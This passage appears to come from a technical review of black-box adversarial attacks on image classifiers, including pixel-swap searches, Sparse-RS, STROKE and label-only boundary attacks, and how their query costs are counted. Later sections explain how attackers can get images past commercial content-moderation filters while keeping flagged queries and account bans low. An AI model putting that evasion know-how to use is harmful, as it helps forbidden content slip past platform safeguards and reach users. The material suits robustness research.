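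Now suppose the attacker swaps one random pixel in the set for one random pixel outside it and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. If the set already contains $j$ helpful pixels, the swap improves it only when two things happen together. The pixel that leaves must be unhelpful, which has probability $(k-j)/k$, and the pixel that enters must be helpful, which has probability $(\gamma-j)/(N-k)$. The expected number of steps to gain one more helpful pixel is one divided by the product of these probabilities. Starting with no helpful pixels, the expected total is

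$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \frac{k(N-k)}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)} = \sum_{j=0}^{9} \frac{20 \times 1004}{(20-j)(50-j)}.$$

The first helpful pixel takes 20.1 steps on average, the fifth 27.3 and the tenth 44.5, and all ten together take about 300. The attacker still proposes swaps at random, but now keeps the helpful pixels already found. The last one takes longest, partly because a random swap would remove a helpful pixel nine times out of 20.

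The estimate of 300 steps applies when each pixel gets its best colour. If only one of the eight corner values worked for each helpful pixel and the attacker picked among them at random, the search would take about 2,400 steps.

Real networks fit the model fairly well for single swaps. On 17 networks, the effect of a swap had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and dropping the other. But the model is biased towards strict acceptance, because a search that accepts only improvements never gets stuck in it. On a real image, two pixels may work only as a pair, and a search that requires improvement at every step may never add the first. Swapping several pixels at once is one way to avoid this. Strict acceptance still seems worthwhile in practice, since the paper's own gradient-guided attack, GRS, failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more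 of the images when it accepted every proposal.

### CornerSearch: rank first, then sample

CornerSearch, from 2019, puts its effort into the proposals, by ranking every corner-coloured pixel before it combines any. Croce and Hein make one list for each wrong class, sorted by how far a pixel lifts that class's logit relative to the true class's, and one more that uses whichever wrong class scores highest. The attacker then draws up to $k$ entries from the top $N$ of a list and applies them together. The entry at rank $i$ comes up with probability

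$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}.$$

With $N = 100$, the setting for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this is 1.99% for the first entry and 0.01% for the last.

The sampling stage only registers whether a combination changes the label, so, as in the one-in-70-million search, failed draws give no guidance for later ones. It works because it draws from the top-ranked entries. If the 50 helpful pixels of the additive model made up half of the top 100 entries, a random draw of 20 would contain ten of them on average, and more than half of all draws would succeed. The ranking takes 8,192 queries, compared with about 300 steps for greedy swaps.

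Croce and Hein attacked Network in Network models on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine larger ones:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 97.38% | 99.56% | 93.26% |
| Median pixels changed | 7 | 2 | 50 |
| Most pixels allowed | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

The ImageNet result covers only 89 images. On CIFAR-10, the attack tries up to 1,000 combinations from each of ten lists before it allows another pixel. An attack that succeeds with two pixels therefore takes at most 18,192 queries, but one that still fails at 50 pixels takes almost half a million. CornerSearch suits a researcher who wants to know how few pixels are enough to fool a network and can run that network on their own computer.

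### SimBA: one direction at a time

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which proposes much smaller changes. The attacker starts with a set of mutually perpendicular directions and a step size $\varepsilon$, then picks an unused direction $q$ at random and adds $\varepsilon q$ to the image. If the true class's probability falls, the attacker keeps the result. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting $\varepsilon q$. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2021) explains that this order saves queries, because the attacker needs to test the subtraction only when the addition fails.

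If the classifier is nearly linear over such a small step, one of the two signs almost always helps. If the plus sign works half the time, each improvement takes 1.5 queries on average. The pixel swaps in the additive model succeed at most once in 20 tries, but each success changes the margin much more.

The simplest directions are single input values, so that each step makes one colour channel of one pixel slightly brighter or darker. The alternative is a set of cosine waves that cover the whole image, among which low frequencies are more likely to fool a network. Because the directions are perpendicular and the attacker never reuses one, the squared sizes of the steps add up. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the resulting limit after $T$ steps:

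$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 \le T\varepsilon^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a hundred steps produce an L2 size of at most 2.

SimBA does not limit how many pixels it changes. Even its single-pixel version relies on many small changes adding up, and on a 224×224 image it has 150,528 directions to try. Changing pixels one by one takes too many queries, so *DP-TRAE* (2025) applies SimBA's random steps to blocks of neighbouring pixels.

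### Square Attack: blocks at the edge of the allowed range

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is also based on changing blocks of pixels, with versions for L-infinity and L2 limits. In the L-infinity version, the attacker first covers the image with random vertical stripes, each shifted by the largest amount the limit allows. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, gives it a new shift, again the largest allowed, and keeps the change if the loss falls.

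This attack differs from SimBA in two ways. The image is always at the edge of the allowed range, so the attacker uses no queries to reach it in small steps. One query also tests hundreds of pixels together, such as the 400 in a 20×20 square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early proposals make large changes and later ones refine them. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) relates the square shape to convolutional filters. A filter adds up values from a small area, so equal shifts to neighbouring pixels can reinforce each other, while independent shifts would partly cancel.

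In untargeted tests on ImageNet networks, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best L-infinity attack of the time. Its median of 24 queries in Roith and colleagues' 2026 comparison suggests that it remains hard to beat. The attack changes nearly every pixel, so it isn't a few-pixel attack, but the few-pixel method Sparse-RS was developed from it.

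### Sparse-RS: swapping part of the set

Sparse-RS, from 2020, applies random search directly to a pixel budget. Croce and colleagues argue that a set of pixels is an awkward thing to optimise with gradients, because an attacker can't move smoothly from one set to another. Random search only has to be able to propose valid sets. In pseudocode, the untargeted attack is:

```
input: image x, pixel budget k, query limit n
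M    <- k random pixels
V    <- a random corner value for each pixel in M
best <- margin of x with the pixels M set to V         (query 1)

for i = 2, ..., n, while best >= 0:
    q   <- max(1, round(alpha(i) * k))
    A   <- q random pixels from M
    B   <- q random pixels outside M
    M'  <- M without A, plus B
    V'  <- old values for the pixels that stay,
           random corner values for B
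    new <- margin of x with the pixels M' set to V'    (query i)
    if new < best:
        M, V, best <- M', V', new

return x with the pixels M set to V
```

The attack always changes the full $k$ pixels because larger changes should succeed sooner. It therefore tests whether $k$ pixels are enough, whereas CornerSearch looks for the smallest number that works.

The share $\alpha$ of swapped pixels falls over the run. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* starts it at 0.3 for standard networks and 0.8 for robust ones, and halves it at fixed points. With a budget of 50 pixels and a starting share of 0.3, the attacker swaps 15 pixels at a time, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1.

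The additive example shows why the share of pixels swapped should shrink. When none of the 20 pixels in the set is helpful, swapping six at once brings in at least one helpful pixel 26% of the time, compared with 5% for a single swap. Once the set contains nine helpful pixels, a six-pixel swap would remove 2.7 of them on average and bring in about 0.25, so the attacker would reject almost every proposal.

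For the single-pixel version of the search, Croce and colleagues had already derived a formula of the same kind. To find $k$ of the $m$ most useful inputs among $d$ in a linear model, the expected number of queries is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(d-k)k}{(k-i)(m-i)}.$$

This is the additive model's sum with every pixel in the set required to be helpful. If any 50 of the best 1,000 pixels in an ImageNet image are enough for the attack to succeed, the formula gives about 11,700 queries, far fewer than the 150,528 needed to measure every input value separately.

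With 50 pixels, Croce and colleagues reached error rates of 98.2% on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation and 95.8% on a ResNet-50, using 500 ImageNet images and at most 10,000 queries per image. CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0% on 100 images, with 600,000 queries. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on every image that the VGG had classified correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. The low median reflects the network's fragility as much as the attack's strength.

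Sparse-RS is also useful when gradients exist in principle but take too much computation. Two MNIST classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, run 50 steps of gradient descent, repeated 1,000 times, for each prediction. Differentiating through this process is impractical, and the classifiers had looked robust under earlier attacks. With 12 pixels and five runs of 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised their error rates to 55% and 51%, while CornerSearch reached only 29% and 28% with 50,000 queries. These figures come from just 100 images, but the gap is too large to attribute to the small sample.

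Croce and colleagues also adapted the search to patches, which are squares that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any colours. Their Patch-RS alternates between moving the patch and changing its content. The moves get shorter over time, and the content changes in smaller and smaller squares until the attacker adjusts single colour channels. A 20×20 patch fooled VGG on 87.8% of images and ResNet on 79.5%. The patch covers 400 pixels, eight times as many as the 50-pixel attack changes, but it succeeded less often, so being able to scatter the pixels is a considerable advantage.

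### BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel

Sparse-RS uses query results to decide which pixels to keep, but it draws new pixels uniformly throughout the search. BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) addresses this limitation. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes it as a Bayesian search with a learnable mask, which records which pixels to change. In such a search, the results of earlier queries change the probability of drawing each pixel next.

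*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a surrogate model's gradient to choose the order in which it tries pixels. It sums the gradient's absolute values over each pixel's three channels and sorts the pixels by that sum. At each pixel in turn, it queries the attacked network on all eight combinations of the highest and lowest allowed channel values. It keeps the best combination if that lowers the network's margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. A misleading surrogate therefore wastes queries but can't increase the margin.

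Wang and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with no limit on how far a colour could change and at most 20,000 queries:

| Attacked network | BruSLeAttack, success | Average queries | GreedyPixel, success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 367 | 100% | 318 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0% | 913 | 99.9% | 980 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 99.3% | 391 | 99.9% | 477 |
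| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 98.6% | 1,509 | 100% | 1,620 |

The attacks had different pixel budgets, so GreedyPixel's slightly better results don't show which attack is stronger at the same $k$. BruSLeAttack could change 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. GreedyPixel had no such limit. At eight queries per pixel, its average query counts correspond to visits to about 40 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 60 to 200 on ImageNet, though it may have left some of those unchanged.

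GreedyPixel does badly under a fixed pixel budget, even when the attacked network itself is the surrogate. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this by restricting it to the first $k$ pixels on its list. With 50 pixels, a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 still classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 5.3% after Sparse-RS. GreedyPixel is at a serious disadvantage with so few pixels because it fixes its order from the original image and never swaps a poor pixel for a better one.

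The surrogate also improves GreedyPixel's success rate only modestly. In a test on the ImageNet ResNet-50 that limited changes to 4 levels out of 255, the attack succeeded on 60.0% of images with the best surrogate order and 54.9% with a random order. With the attacked network's own gradient, it reached 86.1%. Most of the attack's success seems to come from its acceptance test and from trying all eight combinations.

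Wang and colleagues claim that after one pass over the image, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss. But pixels interact, so the best value for the first pixel may be different once the attacker has changed the thousandth. Only a full pass with no accepted changes would establish the claim.

### STROKE: searching over simple shapes

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) searches over lines instead of pixels. A stroke is a filled rectangle with a position, angle, length, width and colour, and the finished image looks scratched or drawn on. In the main untargeted experiments on ImageNet, each stroke was 24 pixels long and one or two wide.

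The search has two phases. In the first, the attacker tries 25 random strokes, adds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the original label, and repeats. The best of the 25 is added even if it raises that confidence. In the second phase, the attacker removes one stroke, tries 25 replacements and uses one only if it lowers confidence more than the removed stroke did. With a 1% area setting on ResNet-50, the first phase alone succeeded on 64.0% of images, and both together on 84.6%. The second phase also adds queries, so its stricter acceptance rule may not explain the whole gain.

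These are the success rates on 500 ImageNet images with up to 10,000 queries:

| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1% of area | 92.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Untargeted, 2% of area | 98.4% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Targeted, 1% of area | 31.8% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| Targeted, 2% of area | 43.0% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

One per cent of a 224×224 image is about 500 pixels, ten times the usual budget for scattered pixels. Individual images can also exceed 1%, because the attack moves to its second phase only when the average coverage over the whole batch reaches the threshold. Images that succeed early stop collecting strokes but still count towards the average, so difficult images can go well beyond it. If nine images in ten succeeded with 0.3% of their area covered, the tenth could reach 7.3% before the average got to 1%, unless it reached the cap on strokes first. Gupta and colleagues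 call the settings "nominal" for this reason, and it may partly explain their lead over Patch-RS (98.4% against 92.4% on ResNet-50 at 2%).

The evidence that simple shapes make a good search space is more convincing. With circles and ellipses of about the same area as the rectangles, the attack succeeded on 95.2% to 97.6% of images on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, so it doesn't depend on rectangles. It is also faster than Patch-RS, taking 0.22 seconds per image against 0.77 on the same hardware.

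### Large images, small budgets and chosen targets

The additive model suggests that random search is slow when helpful pixels are a small share of the image, and that image size isn't a problem in itself. If an ImageNet image had the same share of helpful pixels as the CIFAR-10 example, about 5%, finding ten of them with a budget of 20 would take about 270 steps. If it had only the same number, 50 among its 50,176 pixels, the search would take about 15,000 steps, more than the 10,000 queries allowed in most experiments.

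Attacks that visit pixels one by one have a further difficulty with large images, because they may run out of queries before reaching every pixel. Limited to changes of at most 4 levels and 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeded on 98.8% of ImageNet images at 64×64 but on only 60.0% at 224×224, where it could reach only 2,500 pixels. With a limit of 100,000 queries, it succeeded on 98.1% of the larger images.

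Small budgets make the attack harder because fewer of the chosen pixels can be unhelpful. In the additive example, cutting the budget from 20 pixels to 10 raises the expected number of steps from 300 to about 690. Every pixel then has to be helpful, and finding the tenth alone takes about 250 steps. With nine pixels, the attack can't succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran Sparse-RS at several budgets, each with 10,000 queries. A standard CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 22.0% against 3 pixels, 6.8% against 5 and 0.1% against 10. A standard ImageNet ResNet-50 had 20.0% against 20 pixels, 5.3% against 50 and 1.7% against 100.

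A low success rate at a small budget can mean that no working set exists or that the search failed to find one. On XCiT-S12, a robust ImageNet transformer, Sparse-RS clearly missed working sets. Doubling its budget from 50 to 100 pixels reduced the model's robust accuracy only from 40.3% to 34.0%, while GRS reduced it to 14.5% with a budget of 100 pixels.

Targeted attacks are even harder because the chosen class has to score higher than every other class, so fewer pixels help and the attacker has to change more of them. If only 25 pixels in the CIFAR-10 example were helpful and the attack needed 15, the expected number of steps would rise from 300 to about 1,700. Croce and colleagues gave Patch-RS's targeted attacks four times the area and five times the queries of its untargeted attacks, but the success rate still fell from 87.8% to 72.7% on VGG and from 79.5% to 55.6% on ResNet.

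The number of classes seems to matter too. With a 5% area setting and a limit of 5,000 queries, STROKE's targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and took 186 queries on average. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of 10, they succeeded on 80.8% of images and took an average of 1,551 queries.

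## What queries cost and how they are counted

Sparse-RS fooled one ImageNet network with a median of 25 queries, while the original one-pixel attack needed an average of 25,600 on another. Sparse-RS could change up to 150 pixels per image, and its median includes every attacked image, whereas the one-pixel average includes only successful attacks. To interpret a query count, a reader needs to know which attacks it includes, how much the attacker could change and when the attacker gave up.

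Researchers began counting queries fairly recently. Evans (2017) states in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* that earlier work on black-box attacks did not explicitly try to minimise queries. Evans used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each query from the results so far, and needed about a tenth as many queries as a random strategy when the attacker could make only small changes to the input.

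### Limits, averages and curves

Most experiments limit the queries per image, often to 10,000. An attack fails if the network still gives the right label when the queries run out. Researchers then report a mean or median number of queries, and must decide how to count the failures.

Suppose two attacks each try 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 20 easy images with 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack B succeeds on the same 20 images with 100 queries each, succeeds on 70 more with 2,000 queries each, and fails on the other 10.

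| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images broken | 20 | 90 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 100 | 1,578 |
| Mean queries, all images | 8,020 | 2,420 |
| Median queries, all images | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Total queries per broken image | 40,100 | 2,689 |

Averaged over successes, A looks almost 16 times as cheap, although B is at least as good on every image. B's average is higher only because it also breaks harder images. If $s$ is the success rate, $m$ the mean over successes and $Q$ the limit, the total number of queries per broken image is

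$$m + \frac{1-s}{s}\,Q.$$

Which of two attacks appears to need fewer queries can depend on whether the average covers only successful runs or all runs. Roith and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with patterns made of low-frequency cosine waves. Consensus-based optimisation averaged 1,175 queries per success and NES averaged 3,418. But consensus-based optimisation succeeded on only 19.6% of images, compared with 68.7% for NES, and over all runs the averages were 8,243 and 5,443. Roith and colleagues report both averages and recommend the one over all runs when success rates differ a lot.

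In the one-pixel test on the same network, successful runs averaged 32 queries for the search that keeps a single candidate and 1,367 for differential evolution. Dividing the average over all runs by the success rate, which also counts queries from failed runs, gives about 223,000 queries per successful attack for the single-candidate search and 132,000 for differential evolution.

These totals assume that the attacker always continues to the query limit, which is a poor strategy for the single-candidate search. If nearly all of that search's successes came within 100 queries, an attacker who stopped there would need only about 2,300 queries per broken image. The single-candidate search may well be the better choice for an attacker who has many images and needs any one of them to work, but a method with a higher success rate is better for one who needs a particular image to work.

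An average over all runs depends on the query limit if failed attacks are counted at the full limit, as Gupta and colleagues do. With 1% of the area on a ResNet-50, STROKE averaged 1,045 queries with a limit of 5,000 and 1,469 with a limit of 10,000, while its success rate rose only from 90.0% to 92.8%. A median over all images doesn't have this problem as long as more than half the attacks succeed.

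Plotting success rate against the number of queries avoids most of these difficulties. Readers can pick their own query limit and see whether one attack succeeds more often at every limit or only at low ones.

### Queries that go uncounted

Published counts usually start when the attack on an image starts, so they leave out the queries an attacker makes beforehand. Learning an OPPSLA program could take millions of queries, and training a surrogate takes thousands. Evans warned that an effective surrogate might need a very large number of training examples. Step sizes and population sizes also need tuning. A researcher can tune them on a local copy of the network, but an attacker without one would have to use the real service or accept settings that worked elsewhere.

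Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computation. Gupta and colleagues compared STROKE with IMPACT, a 2025 attack that evolves several irregular patches. STROKE averaged 796 queries and IMPACT averaged 839, but STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image and IMPACT took 22.53 seconds.

Figures copied from another paper are less reliable than a rerun. For their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues used IMPACT's published results, which gave an average of 1,044 queries for the setting in which the rerun needed 839. Roith and colleagues found a larger gap with SimBA. The SimBA paper reported a 97.8% success rate on Inception v3 with an average of 1,283 queries. Using the original code, Roith and colleagues got 86.9% and 2,112, possibly because they attacked different images.

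### Image size, pixel budget and target class

The number of single-pixel candidates grows in proportion to the number of pixels in the image, and so does the number of queries needed to estimate every derivative. With random search, the number of queries grows much more slowly. BruSLeAttack averaged 367 queries on a CIFAR-10 network and 913 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, or 2.5 times as many for an image with 49 times as many pixels. The number of pixels it could change also rose from 10 to 50, which must have helped, although 50 was a smaller share of the larger image.

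An attack usually needs fewer queries when it has a larger perturbation budget. When Gupta and colleagues increased STROKE's area from 1% to 2%, the average fell from 1,469 to 796 queries on ResNet-50 and from 231 to 176 on VGG-16. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it rose slightly, from 1,106 to 1,131.

Choosing the wrong class in advance costs far more than either of these. These are STROKE's averages over all runs, with 2% of the area and a limit of 10,000 queries:

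| | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 796 | 7,544 | 43.0% |
| VGG-16 | 176 | 4,417 | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,131 | 5,684 | 70.8% |

The true gap on ResNet-50 is larger than the table shows, because more than half the targeted attacks reached the limit before finishing. Attacks that change the whole image slightly show the same pattern. In Roith and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, queries per success rose from 250 to 6,321 for consensus-based optimisation and from 1,044 to 5,931 for NES.

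### Lower bounds

A lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs is harder to prove than an upper bound, which follows easily because an attacker can always try every candidate. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derive a lower bound by treating the trained classifier as the outcome of a random draw. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the data distribution, but not the training examples.

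Each query gets a yes-or-no answer, so $q$ queries can lead the attacker to at most $2^q$ different attacks. Suppose any one fixed attack works against at most a share $s$ of the classifiers that training could have produced. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ then needs

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

If no fixed attack works against more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. Training that produces very varied decision boundaries therefore makes attacks harder.

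Głuch and Urbanke work out how many queries an attacker needs in two cases. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. On a toy task with points on two parallel lines, the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set. The second is a network with quadratic units that separates points on two spheres, where the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. They expect ordinary neural networks to be much less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

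The assumptions are some distance from a few-pixel attack on ImageNet:

- The task has two classes, which are perfectly separable, and the classifier returns only a label.
- The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true label of every point.
- The limit on the change is an L2 limit.
- "Success" means reaching a set share of the errors that a white-box attacker could cause, across the whole data distribution. After the queries end, the attacker must have a change ready for every input.

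Score-based access weakens the bound, because an answer with about 1,000 possible values can carry as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. The bound also covers attacks on the whole distribution, so it doesn't give the minimum number of queries needed to fool a classifier on one image.

A more modest bound applies to a single image. If exactly one of the 401,408 corner-coloured candidates works, each query tests one candidate and the attacker has no idea where to look, the search takes 200,705 queries on average, and no ordering can lower that. Attacks need far fewer queries because scores, clusters of working pixels and experience from other images all help the attacker decide where to look.

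### Starting from the wrong label

Label-only attacks usually work back towards the original from a misclassified image, such as a photograph of something else. The Boundary Attack of 2017 does this with random steps. It keeps a step if the image is still misclassified and has moved closer to the original. HopSkipJump chooses its direction more carefully. In each round the attacker:

1. uses binary search on the line to the original image to find a point right at the boundary, where the label changes;
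2. adds $n$ small random changes $r_i$ to this point, queries each result, and records $z_i = 1$ if it is misclassified and $z_i = -1$ if not;
3. averages them into a direction, $\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i r_i$, which points roughly towards the misclassified side;
4. takes a large step in that direction, halving it until the image is misclassified.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports how many queries these attacks take on an ImageNet ResNet-50. To reach a median L2 size of 10, the Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump needed 1,752, using 93% of them to estimate directions. Turning 33 black pixels white, or changing every value in the image by about 7 of 255 levels, gives an L2 size of 10. The number of queries rises steeply for much smaller changes, and Debenedetti and colleagues put the original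 Boundary Attack at more than 100,000.

To reach an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries. RayS needed 328; it flips the sign of the perturbation in whole rectangles and checks whether the decision boundary has come closer. Roith and colleagues list an average of 73 queries on a ResNet-50 for Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, but with a perturbation limit about 60% larger.

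Limiting access to the model's output can increase the number of queries far more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. The targeted NES attack needed 2.7 million queries when only labels were available. HopSkipJump and related attacks avoid the repeated sampling that accounted for many of those queries.

### Restoring pixels until only a few are left

The sparse versions start the same way but count changed pixels instead of measuring distance. They restore pixels to their original colours and keep each restoration if the image is still misclassified. Pointwise does this greedily. SparseEvo keeps a population of lists of pixels to leave changed, and evolves shorter lists that still cause misclassification.

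*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, November 2026) restores values in groups, each normally 0.2% of the values that still differ. On an ImageNet image where every value differs, one successful query restores about 300 values. Once fewer than 500 values still differ, the attacker tests them one at a time. After at most 32 tests, a small neural network determines how to form and order the next groups, and whether to make them larger or smaller.

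These are some of the success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50, counting an attack as successful only if it changed no more than the stated share of the 150,528 values:

| | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 0.1% of values | 2,000 | 21.0% | 76.5% |
| Untargeted, 0.1% of values | 5,000 | 21.5% | 89.0% |
| Targeted, 0.5% of values | 10,000 | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| Targeted, 0.5% of values | 20,000 | 29.0% | 75.5% |

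SparseEvo sometimes outperforms RLGPA. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 limited to 5% of the values, SparseEvo succeeded on 90% of images after 1,000 queries, compared with 24% for RLGPA. After 2,000 queries RLGPA led by 99% to 95%, so comparing them at only one of these limits would be misleading.

Zhou, He and colleagues leave score-based attacks out of their query comparison because a score contains much more information than a label. That is sensible for judging search methods, but an attacker choosing between a service that returns scores and one that returns only labels would still want to know the difference. A rough comparison is possible, because the 0.1% limit allows about 150 values, the number in 50 pixels. With scores and 50 pixels, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 98.0% of images for a ResNet-50 with an average of 913 queries, while RLGPA, using only labels, had succeeded on 76.5% after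 2,000. Attacks that see only labels therefore seem to need several times as many queries here, and probably somewhat more, because RLGPA could spread its 150 values over 150 pixels instead of 50.

In targeted attacks, the label-only method may even have a higher success rate. RLGPA succeeded on 45.5% of images when changing 1% of the values with 10,000 queries. STROKE, which uses scores, succeeded on 31.8% with the same number of queries and a nominal 1% of the area. STROKE can only use single-coloured rectangles, which probably limits it more than the lack of scores limits RLGPA.

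RLGPA's network learns from one image to the next, and the per-image query limit doesn't count the queries used on earlier images. On 20 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack left a median of 165 changed values with an untrained network and 23 after the network had trained on 40 other images. At 2,000 queries per image, that training would take 80,000 queries. An attacker could probably skip it, though. A fixed rule that favours values whose groups were successfully restored earlier in the same attack left a median of 25.5 changed values, against 24.5 for the learning version, and the difference was not statistically significant.

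Average query counts are not useful for comparing attacks that keep improving an image until they run out of queries. In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) compared four label-only sparse attacks on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene. In one test all four attacks averaged between 965 and 998 queries, apparently because the limit was 1,000. They differed in the share of pixels they changed, from 3.33% to 5.72%, and in how much they damaged the segmentation. The useful measure for such attacks is the size of the change after a fixed number of queries.

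### Money, time and image files

Suppose a service charges $1 for every 1,000 images, a price invented here to give an idea of scale. The median Sparse-RS attack with 150 pixels would cost 2.5 cents, and a successful one-pixel attack with Su and colleagues' original settings would cost $25.60. Trying every corner value on an ImageNet image would cost $401, and the label-only NES attack would cost $2,700. For most few-pixel attacks, money is a minor obstacle if the attacker wants to fool the classifier on one image.

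Usage limits can matter more. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a limit of 2,400 posts a day on the social network X. If each query required a post, 25,600 queries would take 11 days, and 2.7 million queries would take more than three years.

Real services also return less information than a laboratory network does. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual content that rates each image from 1 to 5. An attacker would see no change until the image moved to the next rating, so a score-based attack would get little more information than a label provides.

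The detector also took ordinary image files as input, with 256 levels per channel. Label-only attacks often measure distances much finer than one level, so Debenedetti and colleagues had to make RayS coarser. This is probably why the detector was harder to fool than their own networks. Few-pixel attacks that use corner values, such as black, white and pure red, avoid this problem because an image file can store those colours exactly.

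The test used 200 images, whereas earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems had used three to five because of the cost. RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable.

### When a flagged image costs more

A moderation system reacts to what it detects. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday pictures attracts little attention, but someone whose images the filter keeps rejecting may lose the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore separate the two kinds of query:

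$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Every query has a basic cost $c_0$, and a flagged query, one that the classifier assigns to a forbidden class, has an extra cost $c_{\text{flagged}}$. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and X, is that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for example, restricts an account for a day after seven violations.

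In every existing attack they tested, at least half the queries were flagged, and in the Boundary Attack 84% were. To reduce this share, they changed how the attacker finds the boundary. Binary search over 1,000 possible positions on a line takes about ten queries, five of which are flagged. If the attacker instead starts at the misclassified end and moves one position at a time, the search may take hundreds of queries, but only the last is flagged.

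Against the commercial detector, this version of RayS needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172, and 311 queries in total instead of 225. Elsewhere, the paper gives the increase in total queries as 21%, which doesn't match these numbers. At seven violations per account, the attack would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. These accounts are hypothetical, since the detector's owner charged the same for every query. An attacker who could buy access to the detector a platform uses could do the whole search there and upload only the finished image to the platform.

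The trick is much less useful for HopSkipJump. The modified attack cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,400 times as many other queries. On ImageNet, it makes about 340 fewer flagged queries and 1.1 million more ordinary ones, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query justifies making at least 3,300 ordinary ones.

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that such attacks treat ordinary queries as free. In their example, the modified HopSkipJump makes a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If the attacker opened a new account on X on reaching each daily limit, the flagged queries would use up ten accounts and the ordinary ones about 400. Debenedetti and colleagues' figures imply closer to 190,000 ordinary queries per 100 flagged, or about 80 accounts, but the objection still holds. An attacker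 could also wait until the next day instead of opening new accounts.

Their alternative adapts to any cost ratio. If a flagged query costs nine times as much as an ordinary one, the attacker tests the point a tenth of the way from the misclassified end instead of the midpoint. The method is binary search when the costs are equal and becomes the step-by-step search when the ratio is infinite. To estimate directions, the attacker samples around a point slightly inside the misclassified region, where fewer queries are flagged, and gives the flagged ones more weight.

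When each flagged query counted as 1,000 unflagged ones, these changes reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 distance on one ImageNet network from 23.72 to 12.28 for the same weighted query total. When each flagged query counted as two, the distance fell from 2.24 to 2.13.

Score-based few-pixel attacks do badly by this measure. They start from the original image, so in an untargeted attack on a filter, every query before the first success is flagged. A Sparse-RS attack that succeeds on its 25th query incurs 24 violations first, enough to restrict three accounts. One that fails after 10,000 queries would get more than 1,400 accounts restricted. Attacks that restore pixels start from an image that already passes the filter, and a query is flagged only when they restore too much. They therefore suit moderated platforms better, even when scores are available.

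### The attacks side by side

Query figures in the table are comparable only between rows with the same letter, which share a network, a goal and a way of counting. Comparisons within three groups still need some caution, because CornerSearch in group C ran on fewer images than Sparse-RS, GreedyPixel in group D had no pixel limit, and Square Attack's figures in group H come from an earlier paper. A dash marks a row that can't be fairly compared with any other. "All" means the average includes failed attacks, and "successes" means it excludes them.

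| Group | Attack | Dataset and network | Access | Goal | Change allowed | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
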